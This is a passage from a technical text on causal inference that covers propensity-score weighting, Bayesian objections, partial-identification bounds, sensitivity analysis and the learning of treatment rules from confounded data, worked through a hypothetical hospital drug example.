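Suppose coin flips decide which of 1,000 patients get a useless drug, all of them will recover anyway, and 520 get the drug. Weighting by the true probability, 0.5, counts each recovery twice. The weighted recovery rate is then 1.04 with the drug, which is impossible, and 0.96 without it, so the drug appears to raise recovery by 0.08. Weighting by the estimated probability, 0.52, gives 520/0.52 = 1,000 recoveries with the drug and 480/0.48 = 1,000 without it. Both rates are then 1, and the estimated effect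 is zero.

The estimated probability corrects for the 20 extra treated patients because it reflects how the coin fell in this sample, not just how it falls on average. The gain in precision can be large. In the lottery world, where the recovery rates are 0.60 and 0.40, the standard error is 0.044 with the true probability and 0.031 with the estimated one. An analyst using the true probability would need twice as many patients to get the same standard error.

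This does not make a log of the true probabilities useless. Herren and Hahn (2020), in *Semi-supervised learning and the question of true versus estimated propensity scores*, suggest using it in a different way. The analyst puts people with the same true probability into a group and then weights by the share of the group that actually got the treatment. They simulated 10,000 data sets of each size, with two yes-or-no covariates and true probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, and measured how much the estimated effect varied:

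| People | Actual shares in groups with equal true probability | Estimated from the covariates | True probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 1.80 |
| 50 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| 250 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

Weighting by the shares in these groups is as precise as estimating the score from covariates, or slightly more so. Estimating the score from all the covariates can still be more precise when one of them affects the outcome but not the treatment, because it also corrects for chance differences in that covariate. Herren and Hahn point out that an ordinary regression adjustment can also correct for these differences.

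The results from 1998 and 2003 apply where the score is simple or smooth enough to estimate well. In the narrow-bin simulation it isn't, and an analyst who estimates it from the covariate gets a score of 0.5 for everyone and an estimated effect of 0.64. Grouping people by their logged scores, 0.1 and 0.9, gives an estimated effect of zero. So it is usually best to use a log to define the groups, and then count how many people in each were treated.

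### Must a Bayesian ignore the probabilities?

Robins and Ritov also asked whether their result meant abandoning the likelihood principle, and the question has been debated ever since. A Bayesian multiplies a prior, which gives the probability of each possible state of the world, by the likelihood, which is the probability of the data in that state. Rescaling the product gives the posterior. The likelihood principle holds that the likelihood contains all the information a data set has about an unknown quantity, so multiplying the likelihood by a constant makes no difference.

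The probability of one person's record is

P(X) · P(T | X) · P(Y | T, X)

The middle factor, the probability of the treatment the person received, is the same for every hypothesis about outcomes, so it cancels when a Bayesian compares those hypotheses. *Posterior Predictive Propensity Scores and p-Values* (2022) shows that if the priors for the three factors are independent, conclusions about the ATE do not depend on the propensity score. A Bayesian with such priors reaches the same conclusion with or without the log, so the impossibility theorem, which applies to anyone who doesn't use the log, applies to them too.

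*Robins and Wasserman Respond to a Nobel Prize Winner* (2012) makes this point against the economist Christopher Sims. Its example is a survey with 1,000 people and 100,000 covariates, in which the researcher measures each person's outcome with a known probability that depends on the covariates. Almost every combination of covariates contains no people, so the data hardly change a flexible prior that ignores those probabilities. A one-line estimator that weights by the probabilities solves the problem.

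Robins, Hernán and Wasserman (2014) argue in *On Bayesian estimation of marginal structural models* that it is often reasonable for a prior to treat outcomes and assignment as unrelated. In their example, an insurer wants to know how many of its members will have a heart attack next year, and it has data from an epidemiologist who oversampled people who seemed to be at high risk. The insurer hires the world's leading heart expert, who would learn nothing about hearts from the epidemiologist's sampling rule, because the rule only reflects the opinions of someone who knows less. The expert's beliefs about risk are therefore independent of the rule, even though the expert expects the people sampled most heavily to have more heart attacks.

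Sims replied that independence is a strong assumption. If outcomes and sampling were unrelated, one could discard everyone whose outcome is missing and analyse the rest without adjustment. A prior that makes them independent therefore comes close to assuming that there is no selection bias, which is the main danger.

A calculation supports Sims. Suppose we draw the recovery rate in each of a million bins independently from a prior, without regard to the chance of treatment in that bin. The correlation between recovery rate and chance of treatment across the bins then has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.001. In the narrow-bin simulation, the correlation is 1. The prior looks vague about each bin, but it puts nearly all its probability on negligible confounding overall. *In Nonparametric and High-Dimensional Models, Bayesian Ignorability is an Informative Prior* (2021) calls this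 "prior dogmatism" about selection bias.

Such correlations can arise without anyone designing them. Ritov and colleagues took two unrelated pictures, one from a simulation of a jet of fluid and the other of a human spine. They added noise to one and estimated a weighted sum of its original pixels, using the other picture as the weights. A standard Bayesian method produced a much cleaner picture, but the weighted sum calculated from it had a typical error of 19.01, compared with 1.04 for the sum from the noisy picture. The method's small errors in individual pixels should have cancelled out if the pictures were unrelated in the sense the prior assumed, but pictures have large light and dark areas, and in these two they happened to line up.

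A Bayesian can avoid the problem by letting the prior for outcomes depend on the known probabilities. Ritov and colleagues construct a prior of this kind that essentially reproduces the weighted estimate. Sims instead replaces each person's record with the weighted outcome and models only that. Robins and Wasserman accept that both methods work, but call them "frequentist pursuit" because they serve only to imitate an estimate that was available without a prior. The prior constructed by Ritov and colleagues also gives the right overall mean but, however large the sample, wrong estimates of other quantities, such as the mean among people with a high chance of being sampled.

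A Bayesian who chooses a prior to reproduce the weighted estimate can fairly be accused of imitation. The accusation is weaker if the prior reflects real uncertainty about how strongly treatment and outcomes are related. Independence was the wrong prior for someone with that uncertainty, so linking the two functions corrects a mistake on Bayesian grounds.

Others keep the independent prior and bring in the probabilities afterwards. The blog post *On that example of Robins and Ritov* (2022) uses the posterior to simulate new surveys under the known sampling rule, and gets nearly the weighted estimate. This isn't the posterior mean under the original model, so it's debatable whether it counts as a Bayesian answer or just as an estimator that uses a posterior. *Robust Bayesian Inference of Causal Effects via Randomization Distributions* (2025) instead starts from the known randomization, and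 makes no assumption about how the outcomes are distributed.

A committed Bayesian can also leave the analysis unchanged. Ritov and colleagues prove that whenever a uniformly good estimator exists, the Bayesian estimate also does well, except in a set of worlds to which the prior assigned zero probability, so by the Bayesian's own standards nothing has gone wrong. This reassures only someone who trusts a prior over a million unknown numbers, and few people have beliefs that detailed.

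In an observational study the assignment probabilities are unknown, so every analyst, Bayesian or not, has to assume smoothness, sparsity or something similar. Robins and colleagues describe a side effect of linking the priors for the propensity score and the outcome model. The outcome data then influence the estimated propensity score, and the treatment data influence the estimated outcomes. A mistake in either model can distort the estimates from the other, and the Bayesian generally loses double robustness, which depends on estimating the two separately.

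## What can be concluded when ignorability is weakened or dropped?

Without ignorability, the hospital's table limits the ATE to a range of values rather than a single one. An analyst can report that range and then see how much each further assumption narrows it.

### Bounds with no assumption about assignment

The table doesn't show q, the recovery rate the treated patients would have had without the drug, or r, the rate the untreated patients would have had with it, but each must lie between 0 and 1.

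1. The mean of Y(1) is 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × r, which lies between 0.30 and 0.80.
2. The mean of Y(0) is 0.5 × q + 0.5 × 0.40, which lies between 0.20 and 0.70.
3. The ATE therefore lies between 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40 and 0.80 − 0.20 = +0.60.

The economist Charles Manski applied bounds of this kind to causal effects in 1990. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference*, the statistician William Cochran had used the same idea in 1953 for surveys with missing answers, but gave it up because the ranges were often so wide. A quantity is partially identified when the data are compatible with several values of it, as they are here.

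For a yes-or-no outcome, the interval always has a width of 1. Before seeing any records, we know only that the ATE lies between −1 and +1, so the records halve the range. Adding more patients with the same recovery rates doesn't narrow the interval further.

The interval also always contains zero. The drug can have harmed only the 200 treated patients who didn't recover, and it would have harmed at most the 200 untreated patients who did. If it harms all 400 and helps no one, the ATE is −0.40. Similarly, it can help only the 300 treated patients who recovered and the 300 untreated patients who didn't, so the ATE is at most +0.60. Neither count can be negative, so the lower bound is never above zero and the upper bound is never below it. Without some assumption about assignment or the drug, we can't conclude from any set of records that a treatment helps or harms on average.

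The bounds exclude extreme claims, such as an ATE of +0.70, but they require an outcome with a known minimum and maximum. They exclude nothing for an outcome like income, which has no obvious maximum.

### What extra assumptions add

One common assumption is monotone response, which here means that the drug harms nobody. Other assumptions concern how patients came to get the drug.

| Added assumption | What it implies | ATE |
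|---|---|---|
| None | q and r between 0 and 1 | −0.40 to +0.60 |
| The drug harms nobody | q at most 0.60, r at least 0.40 | 0 to +0.60 |
| Treated patients had prospects at least as good as untreated ones, with or without the drug | q at least 0.40, r at most 0.60 | −0.40 to +0.20 |
| Both of the above | q and r between 0.40 and 0.60 | 0 to +0.20 |
| Everyone got whichever treatment was better for them, or either if it made no difference | q at most 0.60, r at most 0.40 | −0.20 to +0.30 |

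Monotone response moves the lower bound to zero only because it assumes that the drug does no harm. In the hidden-severity world, a doctor favoured mild cases and the drug lowered the recovery rate by 0.10, so the assumption is false and the range excludes the true ATE.

The assumption about prospects is easier to defend, because the hospital could ask the doctor which patients seemed to need the drug. The assumption holds in the hidden-severity world, and the range of effects it allows includes −0.10. It doesn't settle whether the drug helps, but it implies that the drug's effect is at most the raw difference of +0.20.

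### Two ways to limit hidden confounding

Manski's bounds allow for a doctor with perfect foresight. For the ATE to be −0.40, every patient who would have recovered with the drug must have received it, and every patient who would have failed to recover without it must not have received it. Real doctors cannot predict outcomes that well, and would not choose treatments this way if they could, so it is reasonable to limit how strongly treatment can depend on anything outside the records. A sensitivity analysis sets such a limit, Γ, where Γ = 1 means that ignorability holds, and calculates which effects remain possible.

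The two best-known versions both use the odds of treatment, which are the probability of getting it divided by the probability of not getting it. Rosenbaum's model, from 1987, compares any two people who have the same X:

1/Γ ≤ (one person's odds of treatment) / (the other's) ≤ Γ

Rosenbaum's model works best for matched pairs, in which one of two similar people got the treatment. Under ignorability, each was equally likely to be the treated one. The model allows that probability to lie anywhere between 1/(1 + Γ) and Γ/(1 + Γ) for either person. At Γ = 2, the range is 1/3 to 2/3.

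Suppose the hospital pairs its treated and untreated patients at random. In about 180 of the 500 pairs, only the treated patient recovers, and in about 80, only the untreated one does. The other pairs are uninformative because both patients have the same outcome. If the drug has no effect on anyone, then under ignorability the 260 informative pairs are like 260 coin flips, and 180 heads is extremely unlikely. At Γ = 2, the treated patient could be the one who recovers in up to two thirds of these pairs on average, or about 173, and a result of 180 or more could occur about one time in five. The largest possible p-value passes 0.05 at a Γ of about 1.8. For matched pairs from LaLonde's job-training data, *A First Course in Causal Inference* reports a p-value of 0.002 at Γ = 1, which rises to 0.05 at Γ = 1.23.

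Zhiqiang Tan proposed the marginal sensitivity model in 2006. It compares each person with the average for people who have the same X:

1/Γ ≤ (true odds of treatment) / (e(x) / (1 − e(x))) ≤ Γ

An analyst can estimate only the denominator.

The same Γ means different things in the two models. Suppose the drug has no effect, so the patients who recovered would have recovered without it. Of these patients, 300 got the drug and 200 didn't, so their odds of treatment are 1.5. The odds for the other patients are 200 to 300, or 1/1.5. Tan's model compares each group's odds with the overall odds, which are 1, so Γ must be 1.5. Rosenbaum's model compares the two groups' odds with each other, so Γ must be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

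Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya (2017), in *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap*, prove how the two models are related in general. If nobody's odds differ from the average by more than a factor of √Γ, no two people's odds can differ by more than a factor of Γ. Conversely, if no two people's odds differ by more than a factor of Γ, nobody's can differ from the average by more than that, since the average lies between the extremes. Anyone comparing the Γ of two studies should therefore check which model each one used.

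### The bounds under Tan's model

Tan's model suits inverse probability weighting, because limits on the odds of treatment are also limits on the weights. For a treated person,

1 + ((1 − e(x))/e(x)) · (1/Γ) ≤ weight ≤ 1 + ((1 − e(x))/e(x)) · Γ

With e(x) = 0.5, each treated patient's weight lies between 1 + 1/Γ and 1 + Γ. The weights must also average 2, because the 500 treated patients represent all 1,000. The same limits apply to the untreated patients' weights.

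At Γ = 2, each weight lies between 1.5 and 3. To find the lowest possible mean of Y(1), we give as little weight as possible to the treated patients who recovered.

1. The 300 who recovered get a weight of 1.5 each and represent 450 patients.
2. The 200 who did not recover must represent the other 550, so their weight is 2.75, which is within the limit.
3. The mean of Y(1) is then 450/1,000 = 0.45.

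For the highest mean of Y(1), the 200 treated patients who did not recover get a weight of 1.5 and represent 300 patients. Those who recovered represent the other 700, so the mean is 0.70. The same steps for the untreated give a mean of Y(0) between 0.30 and 0.55. The ATE therefore lies between 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10 and 0.70 − 0.30 = +0.40.

| Γ | Mean of Y(1) | Mean of Y(0) | ATE |
|---|---|---|---|
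| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.20 |
| 1.2 | 0.56 to 0.63 | 0.37 to 0.44 | +0.12 to +0.27 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 to 0.67 | 0.33 to 0.50 | 0 to +0.33 |
| 2 | 0.45 to 0.70 | 0.30 to 0.55 | −0.10 to +0.40 |
| 4 | 0.38 to 0.75 | 0.25 to 0.63 | −0.25 to +0.50 |
| No limit | 0.30 to 0.80 | 0.20 to 0.70 | −0.40 to +0.60 |

The table runs from ignorability to Manski's bounds. The lower bound for the ATE reaches zero at Γ = 1.5, so to conclude that the drug helps, an analyst must argue that hidden variables change each person's odds of treatment by a factor of less than 1.5.

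These figures don't allow for sampling error in the recovery rates. With only 1,000 patients, a 95% confidence interval that does would already reach zero at a Γ of about 1.3. Tan's original method didn't account for sampling error. Zhao and colleagues account for it by randomly resampling the data many times, recalculating both bounds each time, and discarding the most extreme results at each end.

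Their bounds can be too wide, because they don't require the weights to average correctly at each value of X. Dorn and Guo (2021), in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing*, show how much difference this can make. Suppose a hospital has 500 young patients, who all recover, and 500 old patients, none of whom recover, and half of each group got the drug. At Γ = 2, giving a weight of 3 to the treated young patients and 1.5 to the treated old ones produces a mean for Y(1) of 0.67. But the 250 treated young patients would then represent 750, and the hospital has only 500. If the weights in each age group must add up to 500, the mean is exactly 0.50. It stays there however large Γ is, because if some young patients would fail to recover with the drug, at least a few of them would have been treated.

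Dorn and Guo prove that their bounds are sharp, meaning that every ATE between them is compatible with the data and the chosen Γ. If bounds aren't sharp, the interval may include zero only because it is wider than the data and Γ require. Their estimation method relies on a model of how outcomes vary at each X, but if that model is wrong, the interval tends to be too wide in large samples instead of too narrow. *Model-assisted sensitivity analysis for treatment effects under unmeasured confounding* (2022) gives a similar guarantee for its bounds, provided that either the propensity model or the model of mean outcomes is right.

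Recording good predictors of the outcome narrows the range of possible effects, even if they don't remove the hidden confounding. When outcomes are normally distributed at each X, Dorn and Guo's formula at Γ = 2 puts the true ATE within about 0.55 standard deviations of the estimate, using the standard deviation of outcomes among people with the same X. If blood pressure has a standard deviation of 10 points among patients with the same records, hidden confounding could shift the estimate by up to about 5.5 points. If better records cut that standard deviation to 5 points, the shift would be at most about 2.7 points.

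### Is the doctor's Γ 2 or 4?

The true ATE in the hidden-severity world, −0.10, equals the lower bound at Γ = 2, even though the actual Γ in that world is 4. The doctor gave the drug to 80% of mild cases and 20% of severe ones, so the odds of treatment were 4 for mild cases and 1/4 for severe ones, each a factor of 4 away from the overall odds of 1.

Both figures are correct, because they measure the confounding through different variables. Across the hospital, 450 patients would recover with the drug, and 300 of them got it, so their odds of getting it were 300/150 = 2. Of the 550 who would not recover with it, 200 got it, so their odds were 200/350, or 1/1.75. The corresponding odds for Y(0) are 1.75 and 1/2. The confounding never exceeds a factor of 2 when measured through either potential outcome.

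The potential outcomes give a smaller number because severity predicts recovery imperfectly. Some mild cases don't recover and some severe ones do, so the patients who would recover include both mild and severe cases. Zhao and colleagues cite Robins's observation that an analyst need only consider a potential outcome as the hidden variable, since a confounder can bias the mean only through its relationship with that outcome.

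The difference matters when someone has to choose Γ. A doctor asked about treatment decisions will naturally talk about severity. If an analyst converts that answer into Γ = 4, the resulting range of −0.25 to +0.50 is valid but wider than necessary.

Some researchers object to using a worst-case Γ. Suppose hidden confounding is strong in one age group that makes up 1% of patents, and absent elsewhere. Γ has to be large enough for that group, so the bounds allow equally strong confounding in everyone else. *An average-case sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* (2022) limits the average departure from the propensity score instead. This makes the bounds less pessimistic, but the analyst has to defend a claim about an average over hidden variables, which is harder to discuss with a doctor.

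Jun and Zincenko (2026), in *Sensitivity Analysis for the Average Treatment Effect under Discrete Unobserved Confounders*, assume that people belong to a finite number of hidden types and don't limit the odds of treatment. They calculate the range of the ATE for each possible number of types. With few types, the range is narrower than a version of Manski's bounds, but beyond a certain number of types the two are the same.

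### Cornfield's argument about smoking

The earliest formal sensitivity analysis was a calculation of how strong a confounder would have to be to account for an entire association. In 1950, Doll and Hill found that smokers were about nine times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer. Fisher theorized that a shared gene led people both to smoke and to develop the disease. In response, Cornfield and colleagues worked out how common such a gene would have to be among smokers to produce that difference.

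Suppose that smoking is harmless. A share f₁ of smokers and a share f₀ of non-smokers carry the gene, and cancer strikes carriers with probability a and everyone else with a lower probability b. The ratio of the smokers' risk to the non-smokers' risk is then

(f₁a + (1 − f₁)b) / (f₀a + (1 − f₀)b)

This ratio is largest when b is zero, where it equals f₁/f₀. The gene must therefore be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. If more than one non-smoker in nine carries it, the theory fails, because more than 100% of smokers would have to carry it. A gene with such a strong link to smoking seemed very unlikely.

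The gene must also raise the risk of cancer at least ninefold. Let G be how many times as common a confounder is among the treated, and D how many times as likely the outcome is for people who have it. Ding's textbook proves that if the treatment has no effect, then

observed risk ratio ≤ G · D / (G + D − 1)

In 2017, VanderWeele and Ding used this inequality to define the E-value. It is the strength that G and D would both need if they were equal:

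E-value = RR + √(RR · (RR − 1))

where RR is the observed risk ratio. The hospital's risk ratio is 0.60/0.40 = 1.5, so its E-value is 1.5 + √0.75 = 2.37. A confounder can explain the whole difference only if G or D is at least 2.37. The other can be smaller, but never below 1.5. For instance, G = 2 and D = 3 would be just enough.

A large 1958 American study of smoking had a risk ratio of 10.73, which corresponds to an E-value of 20.95. Even the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, 8.02, has an E-value of 15.52.

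It's much harder to say whether 2.37 is large. Ding's textbook describes 1.94, from data on mothers' age and premature birth, as fairly large for epidemiology, and by that standard the hospital's result looks robust. But illness severity, which a doctor would obviously consider, exceeds the E-value on both measures in the hidden-severity world. Mild cases are four times as common among the treated as among the untreated, and with the drug they are 3.5 times as likely to recover as severe cases.

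Critics also point out, correctly, that the E-value only transforms the risk ratio and adds no information about the study, although the new scale is easier to interpret. A more practical problem is that comparing E-values between studies can mislead, because each E-value refers to whatever confounding remains after adjustment. An E-value of 2 is more reassuring in a study that recorded thirty important covariates than in one that recorded only age and sex.

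### Can recorded covariates show how large Γ should be?

The data can't determine Γ, because they fit every value equally well. Researchers often use the confounders they recorded to judge which values are plausible, a practice called benchmarking or calibration. They pretend that one recorded covariate is missing, measure how strongly it affects treatment and outcome, and ask whether any unrecorded confounder is likely to be stronger.

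In the kidney-stone data, about half of all patients got the first treatment, but the share was 24% among those with small stones and 77% among those with large ones. If nobody had recorded stone size, allowing for it would have required a Γ of about 3.3. A researcher who has recorded stone size might argue that no remaining confounder is half as important.

*Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Unobserved Confounding with Survival Outcomes* (2025) uses the comparison with recorded covariates to decide whether a conclusion holds. An analyst picks recorded covariates that seem about as important as the hidden ones might be. If the bounds under confounding of that strength exclude a given value, such as zero, the analyst can still conclude that the effect differs from that value. The analyst can also leave out covariates several at a time and average the results.

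*A First Course in Causal Inference* calls the approach intuitive but reports no known formal justification for it. The approach mainly assumes that the hidden confounders resemble the recorded ones. This is plausible if researchers chose what to record because it mattered most, but much less so if they recorded what was easy to measure. The hospital's records contain age and sex because clerks enter them on a form, but they omit the doctor's impression of a patient's breathing.

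Leaving out a covariate can also understate its importance if another covariate contains the same information. In a data set with both age and year of birth, leaving out either one changes nothing, even though age may be the strongest confounder. The 1,000 patients provide no benchmark because they all have the same recorded covariates.

*Calibrated sensitivity models* (2024) argues that comparing Γ with measured confounding after the analysis has shortcomings, and proposes building the comparison into the model. In these models, Γ limits hidden confounding to a multiple of measured confounding, so Γ = 1 means that hidden confounding is no stronger than measured confounding. This makes Γ easier to interpret and requires the analyst to treat measured confounding as part of the estimate. The analyst still has to justify the chosen multiple, for example why it should be 1 and not 5.

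Knowledge from outside the data is a better basis for choosing Γ, when it exists. Cornfield could draw on what people knew about genes and behaviour. Zhao and colleagues describe a case where such a judgment would have been difficult. A 1990 review concluded that the data strongly supported the claim that carotenoids in the diet protect against lung cancer. Four years later, a large randomized trial of beta carotene found 18% more lung cancer among the men who took it. They think the most probable reason for the conflict is that people who take vitamins tend to be healthier and better off, and the earlier studies had not adjusted for this well enough.

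If no single value of Γ can be defended, an analyst can report the value at which the conclusion changes (1.5 for the hospital) and let readers judge whether it is plausible. This is less helpful to someone who has to choose a treatment. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) uses bounds of this type to choose treatments directly.

### When a single answer is possible without ignorability

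Instead of bounding the ATE, Cai and colleagues work out exactly which assumptions are enough to identify it. They describe one treatment arm with two functions. P(x, y) is the distribution of covariates and potential outcomes, and p(x, y) is the probability that people with covariates x and potential outcome y get the treatment in question. The records show only the product of the two, which is how often people have covariates x, get the treatment and then have outcome y.

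For the drug arm, the lottery world (in which a coin flip assigned the drug) and the hidden-severity world split this product differently:

| | Lottery world | Hidden-severity world |
|---|---|---|
| Would recover with the drug | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Probability that they got it | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Got the drug and recovered | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Would not recover with the drug | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Probability that they got it | 1/2 | 4/11 |
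| Got the drug and did not recover | 0.20 | 0.20 |

An assumption, in this framework, is a list of permitted distributions and permitted assignment functions. Cai and colleagues prove that the ATE is identified if and only if any two permitted combinations, (p, P) and (q, Q), meet at least one of these conditions:

- they have the same mean outcome;
- they have different distributions of covariates;
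- p(x, y) · P(x, y) differs from q(x, y) · Q(x, y) somewhere.

If the means agree, the ATE is the same whichever combination is true. If either of the other conditions holds, unlimited data would distinguish the combinations. If all three fail, two worlds can have identical records but different ATEs. Only combinations that could be part of a valid study count. The same condition determines whether the average effect on the treated is identified.

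The theorem nearly restates the definition of identification, but it is useful because it separates restrictions on assignment from restrictions on outcomes and shows that an analyst can trade one for the other. Ignorability with overlap permits every distribution of outcomes and restricts only assignment. It requires p(x, y) to be the same for every y, which excludes the hidden-severity world. Ignorability with overlap is therefore sufficient for identification but not necessary.

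At the other extreme, an analyst can assume only that every probability of treatment lies between c and 1 − c, whatever the hidden variables. This assumption is very weak when c = 0.1, because the odds of treatment can range from 1/9 to 9, which allows a Γ of up to 81 in Rosenbaum's model. Under this assumption, the ATE is identified if and only if any two permitted outcome distributions with different means, and the same distribution of covariates, differ somewhere by a factor of at least (1 − c)/c, which is 9 when c = 0.1. Normal distributions meet this condition because the ratio between two normal curves with different means grows without limit in the tails. Laplace and Pareto distributions also meet it.

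This doesn't help the hospital, because a yes-or-no outcome has no tails. Recovery rates of 0.60 and 0.45 differ by a factor of 1.33, and non-recovery rates of 0.40 and 0.55 differ by a factor of 1.38, both far less than 9.

Even for continuous outcomes, the conclusion depends heavily on the assumption. Two normal distributions whose means differ by a tenth of a standard deviation have densities that differ by a factor of 9 only at about 22 standard deviations from the centre, where no study will ever observe a patient. Unless the analyst also restricts how treatment probabilities vary with the outcome, any real sample would fit both means equally well. The answer would then come from the assumed shape of the distribution at values nobody has observed, and Robins advises against that kind of assumption.

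Cai and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions about outcomes are as untestable as ignorability. The assumptions suit a researcher who knows more about the outcome than about the doctor's decisions, for example because physics determines the shape of the measurement error. For most medical and social data, researchers can more easily learn how people came to be treated.

Instrumental variables replace ignorability with an assumption about an additional variable. Suppose again that the pharmacy in the hidden-severity world runs short of the drug on alternate days, so that 330 of 500 patients get it on well-stocked days and 170 of 500 on short days. On well-stocked days 242 patients recover, and on short days 258 do. Having the drug in stock therefore lowers the recovery rate by 0.032 and raises the treatment rate by 0.32. Dividing the change in recovery by the change in treatment gives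 −0.10, the true effect. This calculation assumes that the stock is unrelated to patients' health, that it affects recovery only through the drug, that a shortage never causes anyone to get the drug, and that the drug has the same average effect on patients whose treatment depends on the stock as on everyone else. If we keep only the first two assumptions, Manski's reasoning applied to each kind of day gives an ATE between −0.26 and +0.42. *Sharp Instrumental Variable Bounds under The Marginal Sensitivity Model* (2026) combines an instrument with a limit like Tan's. An invalid instrument can be as misleading as a hidden confounder. If a shortage of nurses on short days also lowered everyone's chance of recovery by 0.107, the same division would give +0.23.

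## What goes wrong when a treatment rule is learned from confounded data?

The hospital studies its records to decide whom to treat next, so it needs a treatment rule, a function from a patient's covariates to a decision. Researchers also often turn estimates into advice. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) counted 471 empirical papers in American Economic Association journals, of which 321 made at least one policy recommendation. If hidden confounding has biased the estimates, the recommended rule can be worse than existing practice.

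### Choosing a rule when ignorability holds

The policy value of a rule π is the mean outcome if the hospital applied the rule to everyone:

V(π) = E[ Y(π(X)) ]

Here π(X) is 1 for patients the rule treats and 0 for the rest. A rule's regret is how far its value falls below that of a comparison rule, usually the best one the hospital is willing to consider.

Under ignorability and overlap, an analyst can estimate the value of any rule from old records by inverse probability weighting, using only the patients who happened to get the treatment that the rule would have given them:

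V(π) = E[ 1{T = π(X)} · Y / P(T = π(X) | X) ]

The term 1{T = π(X)} is 1 for patients whose treatment matches the rule and 0 for the others. Regression or a doubly robust estimate can replace weighting. With any of these methods, the analyst estimates the value of every candidate rule and picks the one with the highest estimate.

The candidate treatment rules have to be limited in some way. Opocher describes a 2009 result by the economist Jörg Stoye that applies when the covariates include a continuous variable, such as exact age. If the treatment effect can vary with age in any way, the rule with the smallest worst-case regret is to flip a coin for each patient, regardless of the data. This is because no two patients are exactly the same age, so one patient's outcome is uninformative about another's. In practice, budgets, laws and the need for simplicity already limit the candidates, for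 example to rules that treat everyone above some age.

Kitagawa and Tetenov (2017), in *Who should be treated?*, prove a guarantee for limited lists when the propensity scores are known. Suppose that outcomes lie within a range of width M, that every propensity score is between κ and 1 − κ, and that there are n patients. The expected regret of the rule with the highest weighted estimate is then at most

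C · (M/κ) · √(v/n)

where C is a fixed constant. The letter v stands for the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the list of rules is. It is the largest number of patients whom the rules can divide into treated and untreated in every possible way. For age cutoffs it is 1, and for cutoffs on a weighted sum of d covariates it is d + 1. Four times as many patients halve the bound. Kitagawa and Tetenov also prove that no other method can make the worst-case regret shrink at a faster rate.

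When the propensity scores have to be estimated, the bounds in Kitagawa and Tetenov generally shrink more slowly. In *Efficient Policy Learning*, Athey and Wager (2017) recover regret of order √(v/n) by using doubly robust estimates. Their guarantee holds only in large samples and requires treatment and outcome models accurate enough that the product of the models' errors is negligible.

The main step in Kitagawa and Tetenov's proof shows where ignorability comes in. The learned rule has the highest estimated value, so it can be truly worse than the best rule only if the analyst overestimated the learned rule, underestimated the best one, or both. Therefore

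regret ≤ 2 × (largest error in the estimated value of any candidate rule)

If ignorability holds, these errors come from sampling alone and shrink as the sample grows. Athey and Wager rely on ignorability or a valid instrument for the same purpose. Without either, the errors include a bias that does not shrink with more data, and neither guarantee applies.

### A learned rule that is worse than the old practice

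The 1,000 patients have identical records, so a rule without a random element can only treat all of them or none. In the hidden-severity world, where the doctor favoured mild cases and the drug lowers everyone's chance of recovery by 0.10, the values are:

| Rule | Estimated recovery rate | True recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Treat no one | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| The doctor's old practice | 0.50 | 0.50 |

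The analyst recommends treating everyone and expects 100 more recoveries per 1,000 patients than under the old practice. Instead, the hospital gets 50 fewer than under the old practice and 100 fewer than if it had treated no one. Regression, weighting and doubly robust estimation all give the same estimates, 0.60 and 0.40, so changing the method doesn't help.

Confounding can bias the estimated value of any treatment rule except the old practice. The old practice's value is the share of patients who recovered, which can be calculated without assuming anything about why they got the drug.

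The analyst overestimated the value of treating everyone by 0.15 and underestimated the value of treating no one by 0.15. These errors total 0.30, so the estimated advantage of 0.20 for treating everyone is actually a disadvantage of 0.10, which is the regret.

More data makes the hospital more likely to make this mistake. With 10 treated and 10 untreated patients, the untreated group would look better by chance about one time in eight, and the hospital would then avoid the drug. With 50 in each group, this happens about one time in 60, and with 500 it almost never happens. Testing the rule on patients the analyst set aside doesn't reveal the mistake either, because the same doctor chose their treatments, so the estimate for treating everyone is again 0.60.

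Once the hospital adopts the rule, the recovery rate falls to 0.45. The hospital could not have detected the problem from the old records, and the fall reveals it only after patients have been harmed. If the outcome were five-year survival, the fall would take years to appear. The hospital might also attribute the fall to something else, such as sicker patients this year.

### Searching over many rules

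With more candidate rules, there are more ways for confounding to make a bad rule look good. For example, suppose a hospital has ten wards of equal size, and its drug lowers the recovery rate by 0.05 in every ward. In five wards, doctors tend to give the drug to healthier patients, which adds 0.10 to the estimated effect. In the other five, they tend to give it to sicker patients, which subtracts 0.10. The estimated effect is therefore +0.05 in the first five wards and −0.15 in the other five.

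The errors cancel out in the average, so the estimated ATE of −0.05 is correct. An analyst who considers only treating everyone or no one will rightly choose no one. But an analyst who can decide ward by ward has 1,024 possible rules, and the rule with the highest estimated recovery rate treats only the five wards with favourable estimates. This rule appears to raise the hospital's overall recovery rate by 0.025 compared with treating no one, but actually lowers it by 0.025.

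None of the other 1,023 rules has a more inflated estimate. The search selects for high estimated values, and a rule can have one because it is good or because confounding inflates its estimate. Kallus and Zhou write that such methods can exploit individual effects "that are not really there".

Sampling error causes a similar problem, so Swaminathan and Joachims subtract a penalty for noise before they choose a policy. But noise shrinks as records accumulate, and testing on fresh data exposes a rule that did well by chance, whereas the estimates from the ten wards would stay the same even with a million patients.

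### When the choice is still correct

A biased estimate leads to a worse rule only if the bias changes the order of the candidates. If an analyst overestimates every rule's value by the same amount, the best rule still ranks first.

For a single group of similar patients, the decision depends only on whether the effect is positive. If the drug in the hidden-severity world raised the chance of recovery by 0.10 instead of lowering it, the same doctor's choices would make the effect look like +0.40. That estimate is four times the true effect, but treating everyone would still be the right choice. Confounding reverses a choice between treating and not treating only if the bias has the opposite sign from the true effect and is larger in magnitude.

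Sometimes knowing the direction of the bias is enough. If the doctor had given the drug mainly to severe cases and it still looked helpful, the true effect would probably be larger than it appeared, and the hospital could recommend the drug without knowing how much larger.

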